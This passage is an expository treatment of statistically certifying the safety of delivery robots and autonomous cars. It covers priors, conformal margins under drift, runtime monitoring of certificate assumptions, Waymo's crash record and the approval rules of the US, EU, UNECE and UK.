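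The company usually doesn't know how many of its candidates are unsafe. It can still get an upper limit on the share of passing candidates that are unsafe by dividing δ by the overall pass rate, as Haroon and Fleming suggest. In the first example, 32.5% of candidates pass, so the limit is 5%/32.5%, or about 15%. The true share is half that, because only half the candidates are unsafe.

### Starting from a prior

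A fleet manager wants to know how likely it is that this robot meets its limit, given the test results. Bayesian methods calculate this probability directly. Before testing, the company specifies a prior, which describes how likely each value of the failure probability p is. Updating the prior with the test results produces a posterior, which gives the probability that p is below ε.

*Memory Without Curation* (2026), on robot policies with a learned memory, reports success rates using a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the posterior is a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the success rate has a 95% probability of being above 86.7%. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is almost the same, at 86.1%.

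For the fleet, with a uniform prior, 299 trips without a failure give a 95.1% probability that the robot fails on at most 1% of trips. This looks like the ordinary certificate, but it means something different and depends on the prior.

| Belief before the test | Probability that p is at most 1% after 299 clean trips |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 95.1% |
| Half of designs fail on 0.1% of trips, half on 2% | 99.7% |
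| 1% of designs fail on 0.1% of trips, 99% on 2% | 76% |

Using the uniform prior amounts to believing that half of all designs fail on most of their trips, even though the prior looks neutral. Measured failure rates of the company's earlier versions are a better basis for the prior if the new version comes from a similar process, but a major redesign may have little in common with those versions.

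The company can stop testing at any time and still get a correct posterior probability if its prior is accurate. But if the prior is too optimistic, the Bayesian method does not limit how often the company certifies unsafe robots, whereas δ limits this regardless of prior beliefs. Assessors who distrust a company's prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with a few agreed facts.

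## When a certificate stops being valid

The confidence level accounts for the chance that the test data were misleading, but not for changes after the test. Even with δ set to one in a million, a certificate can become false within a week if the city digs up the pavements, and the calculation does not detect the change.

### How the assumptions fail

A certificate can stop being valid when the mix of ordinary weather changes. A robot that fails on 0.5% of wet trips and about 0.056% of dry ones meets a 0.1% limit if it rains on 10% of trips. In a month with rain on 40% of trips, its failure rate is 0.23%. The increase in rain appears in the weather log before the extra failures occur.

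Changes in how people move show up in the pedestrian predictor's errors. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a navigation policy when people walked at different speeds, behaved differently, or walked in groups instead of alone. A robot can measure most of these errors because three seconds after a prediction it can usually see where the person went. If the certified limit is a miss on 5% of trips, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day should average at most 50 trips with a miss. If trips are independent, a fleet at this limit would have 75 or more on fewer than one day in 2,000. If the miss rate doubled, the count would almost certainly pass 75 on the first day.

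People also adapt to the robot. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) notes that developers often train navigation policies as if pedestrians didn't react to the robot. In the first week, people may keep well away from a delivery robot, but once they notice that it always stops, some will walk straight in front of it. A sign of this adaptation is that people move differently near the robot but not elsewhere, for example by passing closer to it.

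A retrained model is easier to detect, because the robot can compare its software files with the certificate's list at each startup. Deciding what to retest is harder. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for checking the policy, monitors and backup controller together whenever any of them changes. For example, a new policy that drives faster leaves an unchanged monitor less time to react.

Worn hardware causes a gap between commanded and actual motion. Worn brakes, for example, lengthen the stopping distance, which the company can measure with a test stop at the depot each morning.

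Hidden variables are the hardest to notice, because the recordings themselves look fine. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give a small example. A system is in a good or a bad condition with equal probability. One action is always safe in the good condition, but safe only 10% of the time in the bad one. The controller that produced the recordings could see the condition and never took this action in the bad one, so the action looks safe every time. A robot that can't see the condition is safe with probability

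0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

More recordings of the same kind would not correct the error. The delivery company could make it by learning from remote drivers who slow down on ice that the robot's sensors don't record. The error shows up as actions that turn out worse when the robot chooses them than they did in the recordings.

Jing and Nakahira also simulated a car on a road of varying slipperiness, with data from drivers who braked harder where it was slippery. A controller that satisfied a barrier condition computed from these data missed its 80% safety target. Their own method met the target, but they gave it an unbiased estimate of long-term safety, which is hard to get from such data.

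### When a new margin changes how people walk

Calibrating on trips the robot drives itself creates a circular problem. Suppose the company calibrates with a wide margin and finds that a narrower one would be enough. With the narrower margin, the robot drives closer to people, and some of them swerve. The predictor doesn't forecast these swerves, so its errors grow and the new margin may be too small.

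One approach is to alternate between planning the robot's motion and recalibrating, as *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) does in simulated crowds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a bound on how much each update can change people's behaviour, so that the guarantee also holds while the margin is still changing. Their method works as follows:

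1. Start with a margin so wide that it is known to be safe.
2. Drive with it, record how people move, and compute the calibrated margin q for the current plan.
3. Find a new margin r and a new plan such that r ≥ q + β × (change in the plan). Here β is the most that a person's path can shift per unit of change in the robot's commands.
4. Drive with the new plan and repeat.

The new margin and the new plan depend on each other, so step 3 normally requires a search. A formula can replace the search if the plan changes by at most L per metre of margin and κ = βL is below 1. When q is smaller than the current margin r_old, the new margin is

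r_new = (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ).

If the current margin is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5, the new margin is 1.2 metres. If q stays the same, the next margin is 0.93 metres. If q is larger than the current margin, the margin grows by more than the difference between the two.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the predictor assumed the car had no effect on the pedestrian. Each update used 1,000 runs, with α at 10% and δ at 5%. The margin shrank and then settled, and coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. When the team recalibrated after every update but left out the allowance for the changed plan, coverage fell almost to zero in the early updates and recovered only once the margin had settled.

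In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 metre after five, with coverage above 90%. None of the methods compared had a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the allowance prevents accidents.

For a delivery robot, the weak point is β, because the method assumes that people's paths change gradually as the robot's commands change. Someone deciding whether to cross in front of the robot either goes or waits, and a tiny change in the robot's speed can change that decision. No finite β is large enough to cover such a jump. The proof that the margin settles also requires κ to be below one third, but the drone simulation used 0.6. Each update has its own δ, so the chance of a false bound grows with each update, as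 it does with each software release.

### Certificates that allow a stated amount of change

A company can also state in advance how far conditions may drift and widen the margin to cover that drift. Researchers call this robust conformal prediction. For example, if every trip's largest prediction error could grow by up to 20 centimetres, a margin of 0.8 metres becomes 1 metre.

The company might instead allow for up to 3% of trips to be completely different. It has to count all of these as misses, so to keep α at 5% it must calibrate at 2%. With 199 calibration trips, the margin is then the fourth-largest error instead of the tenth-largest. If up to 5% of trips may be completely different, no finite margin is enough.

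For failure bounds the cost is much higher. Let η be the most by which the probability of any event may change between the test and later use (the total variation distance). Then

p_new ≤ ε + η.

If ε is 0.1% and the certificate has to tolerate an η of 1%, the company can claim no better than 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. Allowances like this are acceptable for miss rates of 5% or 10%, but too large for the failure rates a city would tolerate.

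In *When Environments Shift* (2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues reduce the allowance by recalibrating for the conditions the robot observes. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for a given value of a measurable condition, such as traffic density. The robot measures this value, generates 500 to 1,000 artificial errors for it and calibrates on them. The allowance then has to cover only the difference between artificial and real errors.

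The test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten changed environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. When the robot planned its whole route at the start, a margin from the original data led to frequent safety violations, and artificial data without an allowance led to fewer. With the allowance, coverage met the 90% target in all ten environments and the robot was almost always safe. Replanning along the way reduced collisions for every method, even where coverage was poor.

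The permitted amount of change is an assumption. Rahaman and colleagues write that nobody can know it without prior knowledge, and that engineers can treat it as a parameter to tune or estimate it. Estimating it takes data from the new conditions or, if that isn't available, from similar ones. Engineers can get such data for a busier street, but hardly for a city's first snow. Justifying a small permitted change also takes a lot of data. For example, showing that at most 1% of trips in a new district involve something absent from the old ones takes as many trips as a new 1% certificate.

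Whoever signs the certificate must therefore justify the number, for example with measured differences between earlier districts or seasons. The guarantee also doesn't cover how people react to the robot, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

### Margins that adapt after each error

Adaptive conformal inference avoids stating an amount of change. After each prediction, the robot checks whether the person stayed inside the margin and adjusts the level it will use next:

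α_next = α_now + λ(α − e).

Here e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. If the target α is 10% and λ is 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the margin, and a prediction that isn't a miss raises it by 0.5 points. Three misses in a row take the level from 10% to below zero. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) defines the predicted region at that point as every possible position, so the robot can't move without entering it.

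Engineers can cap the size of the prediction region to keep the robot moving, as *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* does. The method's coverage in unfamiliar crowd flows was 79% to 88%, below the 90% target. An earlier adaptive method reached 73% to 85% with regions more than twice as large.

Without a cap, the share of misses over T predictions differs from α by at most

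(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT),

however the conditions change. The proof is simple. The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, so the adjustments after misses and after successes must nearly cancel out. With the values above, the limit is 19/T. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is within 0.2 percentage points of 10%. But the limit allows up to 28 misses in the first 90 predictions.

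This guarantee does not bound the chance of a first collision, because the margin widens only after a miss, too late to prevent a collision caused by that miss. A useless method could also satisfy the guarantee, for example by using no margin for every tenth prediction and an infinite one for the rest. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) acknowledges that its filter may sometimes allow unsafe actions, but says the robot can often still recover.

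### Wrong world models and unfamiliar objects

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests a safety filter that adapts to the errors of its learned world model. The filter uses the model to predict the result of an action and hands control to a backup policy if that result looks unsafe. It measures the gap between the state the model predicted and the state inferred from the next camera image. It uses these gaps to adjust a radius around the predicted state, and judges each action by the worst state within that radius.

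In one simulation, a car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Three existing filters let it hit an obstacle. One relied on disagreement within an ensemble of predictors, but the predictors all made the same mistake. The filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* compared two safety estimates that both came from the wrong model. Cao and Bansal's filter responded as soon as the car entered the zone and steered it away.

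They also made 480 runs on a robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, a more cautious filter had even fewer failures, but it often stalled before finishing.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For the settings used on the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the gap exceeds the radius in at most about 45% of time steps, plus a term that shrinks with the length of the run. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

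*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the semantic maps that Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated in advance for a fixed list of labels. A larger model supplies the correct labels after a short delay. The robot uses them to adjust the size of each obstacle's set of possible labels and to add new kinds of object to its list.

| Method, over 2,195 simulated episodes | Came too close to an object | Reached all targets |
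|---|---|---|
| No object labels | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label only | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Adaptive label sets | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Largest distance for every object | 8.9% | 8.7% |

On a four-legged robot, the sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time, which met the 90% target. But the robot came too close to an object in 5 of 30 trials, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such trials is about 32%. Sets that miss the true label about 10% of the time can miss it many times during a trial. The guarantee also applies only once a hazard's label is on the list, and until then the robot may give the object no extra room.

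### Monitoring the assumptions

Counting serious contacts takes too long to show that a certificate has failed. If the target is one contact every ten years, a tenfold increase still means only one a year. The company has to monitor whether the certificate's assumptions still hold instead.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, that the obstacle detector misses nothing, and that its distance measurements are accurate. Which of these matter depends on the situation. While the detector reports an obstacle, the accuracy of the distance matters and missed detections don't,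 according to their analysis. While it reports nothing, the reverse is true. (Their printed formula swaps missed and false detections.)

Engineers have to combine the monitors carefully because a single cause, such as murky water, can break several assumptions at once. Unless they know how the assumptions are related, they have to add up the probabilities that each one is broken, as with component certificates. A broken assumption can also invalidate the certificate without endangering anyone, as when a car's lens is scratched on an empty street.

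Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a barrier function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the expected value of B never rises as the robot moves, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. The monitor tests this condition with a score like the one for sequential testing of a finished robot. After each step, the monitor multiplies the score by

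1 + λ × (increase in B).

The monitor sets λ before each step based on the changes so far, and keeps it small enough that the score can't become negative. If the barrier condition holds, the chance that the score reaches 20 during a trip is at most 5%. In a test with a learned robot policy, a preset intervention after each alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

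An alarm means that the data no longer support the certificate, not that a collision is coming. The robot can also approach danger without an alarm, because the 5% limit applies only to false alarms. For a fleet with 1,000 trips a day, that limit allows up to 50 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, the company would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 7.3 million, which would make real problems slower to detect. Cao and colleagues also let engineers lower the threshold early in a trip to get faster alarms, but the setting used in their experiments raises the limit on false alarms from 5% to almost 14%.

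Consecutive readings from one robot are closely related, so ordinary statistical tests are invalid for monitoring a conformal margin. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses a sequential test for this reason and suggests that a certifier cite it in the safety case as the method for detecting drift. But the test checks that coverage is correct at every moment, given everything observed so far, while a conformal margin needs correct coverage only on average. The test can therefore raise an alarm on one rainy street while the margin's certificate is still valid.

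### When to suspend the certificate

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that for each monitored assumption, engineers specify the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and who is responsible. The deadline matters because an alarm is useless once the robot can no longer stop in time. For the delivery fleet, the list might look like this:

| Event | How the company notices | Response |
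|---|---|---|
| Change to a learned model, the policy, a monitor or the backup controller | Software files differ from the list on the certificate | Suspend until the new combination passes joint tests |
| Snow, a new district or another condition outside the claim | Weather service, position on the map | Suspend there; test before extending the claim |
| Longer stopping distance, damaged camera | Daily check at the depot | Suspend for that robot; repair and check again |
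| Contact with a person that the robot did not record | Complaint, street camera | Suspend for the fleet, because the failure count may be wrong |
| 15 or more recorded contacts in a week, when the certified rate allows an average of seven | Incident log | Suspend for the fleet and investigate |
| A pedestrian leaves the margin on 75 or more trips in a day | Logged predictions | Widen the margin and recalibrate |
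| More wet, dark or crowded trips than in the test | Trip log | Recalculate the bound for the new mix; run more tests if data are short |
| People pass closer or step out more often than during calibration | Recorded paths near the robot | Recalibrate on recent trips |
| Steady rise in emergency braking, replanning or human takeovers | Weekly trend | Investigate; run new tests if the cause is unclear |

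The limit of 15 contacts would produce a false alarm about once in three years if the robot failed exactly at its certified rate and trips were independent. Bad weather affects many trips at once, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. The company may then want to raise the limits, but *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. The company should write the limits down before deployment and treat any change to them like a change to the software.

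When a certificate is suspended, the company can continue deliveries during retesting by switching to a slower mode it certified in advance, such as driving at walking pace with a remote supervisor watching. That mode needs its own data from the conditions in which the fleet will use it, including the rain or roadworks that caused the suspension.

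## Road mileage, safety cases and approval of autonomous vehicles

One company's robotaxis have now driven far enough in public traffic for their crash record to be informative. The evidence is strong for crashes and injuries but still thin for deaths. Approval bodies use such figures less than one might expect. In Europe and at the United Nations, they mainly ask for a safety case. None of the approval systems of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or the UN appears to require a failure bound with a confidence level.

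### How many miles a demonstration takes

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With one mile as the unit, the zero-failure rule gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

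without a death, at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. At a confidence level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles.

These figures assume that nobody dies. One death during the test raises the mileage required for 95% confidence to 435 million, and two deaths raise it to 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test of the injury rate needs only about 4 million miles if nobody is injured.

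Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show, before a car is released, that its death rate is low enough. That still holds for any new design, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven almost the required distance in regular service. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, some of those miles with nobody on board.

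### Adding what the company knew beforehand

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers learn before the road test. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would include this knowledge, but when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to specify much less about the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to self-driving cars.

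The assessors agree on an engineering goal g, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and on the probability θ that the car already meets it. They also agree on a floor, a rate so low that no car could beat it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the company's claim. If there are no deaths, that prior allows only two possibilities. Either the car's death rate is exactly g, or it is just above the bound ε that the company wants to claim, where a dangerous car is hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

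P(rate ≤ ε) = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

To raise this probability to c, the cars must drive about

n ≈ ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (ε − g)

miles. With the human death rate as ε, a goal a hundred times lower and c at 95%, the results are:

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
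| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other two. An assessor who starts out undecided needs about as many miles as RAND calculated. One who starts out 95% sure needs none, since the conclusion is no stronger than the starting belief. The dispute is therefore about θ rather than the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, or on verification of a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Even so, it is hard to justify being 90% sure that an untried car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

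A single death greatly increases the mileage required. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal then has a death rate at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so it counts heavily against the claim. By their theorem, one death raises the requirement for an assessor who began at 90% from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, almost four times the RAND-style figure. The method also never supports a bound below g, however far the cars drive, because the assessors have not said how likely such low rates are.

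The delivery fleet could use the same formula. Suppose its limit is one contact per 1,000 trips and its engineering goal is one per 10,000. An assessor who is 90% sure that the robots meet the goal needs about 830 trips without a contact, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who is 10% sure needs about 5,700.

Companies can also start with a few vehicles and use their record to justify adding more. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. They use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk while the fleet grows.

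### Crashes and injuries

Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties. It weights the human crash rates by where its own cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. It counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
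|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals here account for uncertainty in the crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark rates, which are probably larger. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

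The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Because these reports include many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, they read the descriptions and counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

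The overall result depends a good deal on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, they considered 25 clearly reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and left out the other 308. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06, but would compare incidents as minor as scratched bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the incidents the researchers left out. Adding that share of Waymo's 308 is a fairer check, and gives about 2.3 per million miles, still clearly below the human rate.

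Insurance claims avoid this problem because each one starts with a request for payment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. The difference is hard to explain as an artefact of reporting, because three kinds of data show a difference in the same direction.

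None of this applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that they must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that an unusually large share of a company's crashes are of one type, but not whether the company crashes often.

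### Deaths

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes motorways. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33% chance of none, so Waymo's record is weak evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

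The longer record to June 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its published figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 2.9 per 100 million miles if all three were fatal and 1.1 if none were, compared with a human rate of 2.2. The count excludes crashes for which Waymo has not obtained a police report.

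A 95% fall in serious injuries with no fall in deaths would be surprising. Waymo adds indirect evidence from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all of these crashes, so the study cannot reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only the software would make.

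### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's totals combine many software versions, some no longer in use. Strictly, a certificate covers only one version, and the average could mask a bad update for a while. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that it checks every new version separately before release. Whether one version's crashes are enough to reveal a problem depends on their severity. A version that drove 20 million miles at Waymo's average rate would be expected to have about 13 injury crashes, so a doubling to 27 would be noticeable. The expected number of crashes with serious injuries would be only 0.2, and a doubling to 0.4 would be undetectable.

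Zhao and colleagues offer an argument for pooling mileage from different software versions, at least as a first approximation. If a simple backup system prevents most accidents, the car's overall safety may stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They also warn against using how often a safety driver takes over as a substitute for crash counts, because takeovers can become rarer when drivers come to trust the car too much.

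The choice of human benchmark is more contentious. Koopman objects to averages that include drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that the average shows how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It does compare its software with a model of an attentive driver in simulation. The insurance study partly addresses Koopman's objection because it also used a benchmark of newer cars. Waymo's property-damage claims were 86% lower than that benchmark, and its injury claims were 90% lower. Teoh and colleagues consider both kinds of benchmark legitimate, but add that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a car safe.

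Reasonable estimates of the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco differ more than fivefold. Waymo puts the rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS figure is an uncorrected average for the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate is below the human benchmark in both comparisons, by 90% in its own data and by 76% in the IIHS data. The reduction therefore seems real, but its exact size is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

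Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no occupants to be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with no one in it. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

A good safety record in one city may not carry over to another. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this figure was based on two crashes. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Its reductions in injury crashes range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so the benefit varies even among cities where it has operated for years. None of the cities in its data has much snow, and the comparison excludes motorways.

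Koopman is concerned that automation could shift risk onto particular groups, and checking this requires separate figures for each group. The IIHS study had too few cases to provide reliable ones. With three cyclist crashes, Waymo's cyclist crash rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to 269% higher than the human rate. The results from Waymo's larger data set are more reassuring.

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
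|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions have fallen least and now account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the benchmark. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rarely ran into the car ahead. Other drivers ran into them 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval includes zero difference. The table doesn't separate children from adults. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. No one has yet published a crash rate that would answer Koopman's question about children near schools.

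### Safety cases

Crash statistics for a new version are available only after its release, so a company needs other evidence to decide whether to release it. A safety case organises that evidence as an argument. The main claim might be that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating conditions. Engineers break this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with a test, an analysis or an inspection.

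Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and checks each new combination of software and hardware against them. The checks cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. The safety case explains why these methods are adequate and includes the results. Crash data from the road then show whether the process worked. *Safety Impact* doesn't give numerical values for the criteria, so readers cannot tell what ε or δ, if any, a version had to meet.

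Koopman helped to write UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. It lists what a safety case should address, from machine learning to maintenance, but sets no maximum failure rate. The company chooses its own targets and has to defend them to an independent assessor. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

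In the delivery fleet's safety case, statistical and engineering evidence might divide up like this:

| Claim | Statistical evidence | Engineering evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot touches someone on at most 1 in 1,000 trips | 2,995 test trips without a contact | Review of how the company chose routes; separate cameras to catch unrecorded contacts |
| The robot stops if its main computer fails | Failure rate of the brake controller | Tests in which engineers switch the computer off while driving |
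| Remote staff respond in time | Distribution of response times | Training records, staffing plan, test of the radio link |
| The evidence still applies after an update | New test trips | Software version control; review of what changed |

Much of the engineering evidence supports the assumptions behind the statistics. Suppose the first claim has 95% confidence, and the assessor sees a 3% chance that the test routes don't represent the city. If the remaining 5% is also treated as a chance of error, the combined chance of error is at most 8%, so the company should not present the claim as 95% certain. The 3% is the assessor's judgement, and no formula provides it. A safety case makes such judgements visible, but it can look complete while omitting a hazard that nobody thought of.

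### What approval bodies ask for

No US federal agency approves a car model before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless operation. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS describes the agency's crash-reporting order as the only national reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation, and asks for standardised reports of miles driven. Without these reports, regulators cannot calculate or bound the failure rate for most companies.

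In the European Union, a national authority approves each type of vehicle. Under the European Commission's rules, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, submits its safety concept and test results, and declares that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, makes spot checks and runs tests.

Some of the tests have fixed pass marks. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Such tests catch gross faults but give little information about the probability of failure. Ten successful runs in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle fails in fewer than 26% of such situations.

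The closest thing to a required ε is the indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which has no specified δ. Road tests could not confirm this target before approval, because doing so at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. The European Commission still limits most fully automated types to 1,500 registrations a year, and lifted the limit in March 2026 only for automated valet parking. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

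The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where many countries, including some outside Europe, agree on vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. One set is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, a process called type approval. It had not taken effect by early December 2026 because the United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted only after six months, unless more than a fifth of them object. The other set, a global technical regulation, also suits countries without type approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the United States said it would publish the draft for public comment.

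Both sets require a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after release. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also have an audited management system and use simulators that meet credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the technical regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance figure.

The UN standard of comparison is a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance. Under the proposal, the standard is a general concept, manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than the others. Turning this standard into an ε would be hard, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

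**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes nearly the same comparison, requiring the government to set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself does not specify a failure rate or a confidence level. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain proposed in the UNECE talks that manufacturers could either model a reference driver or describe how a careful driver behaves. The second option does not require a failure probability.

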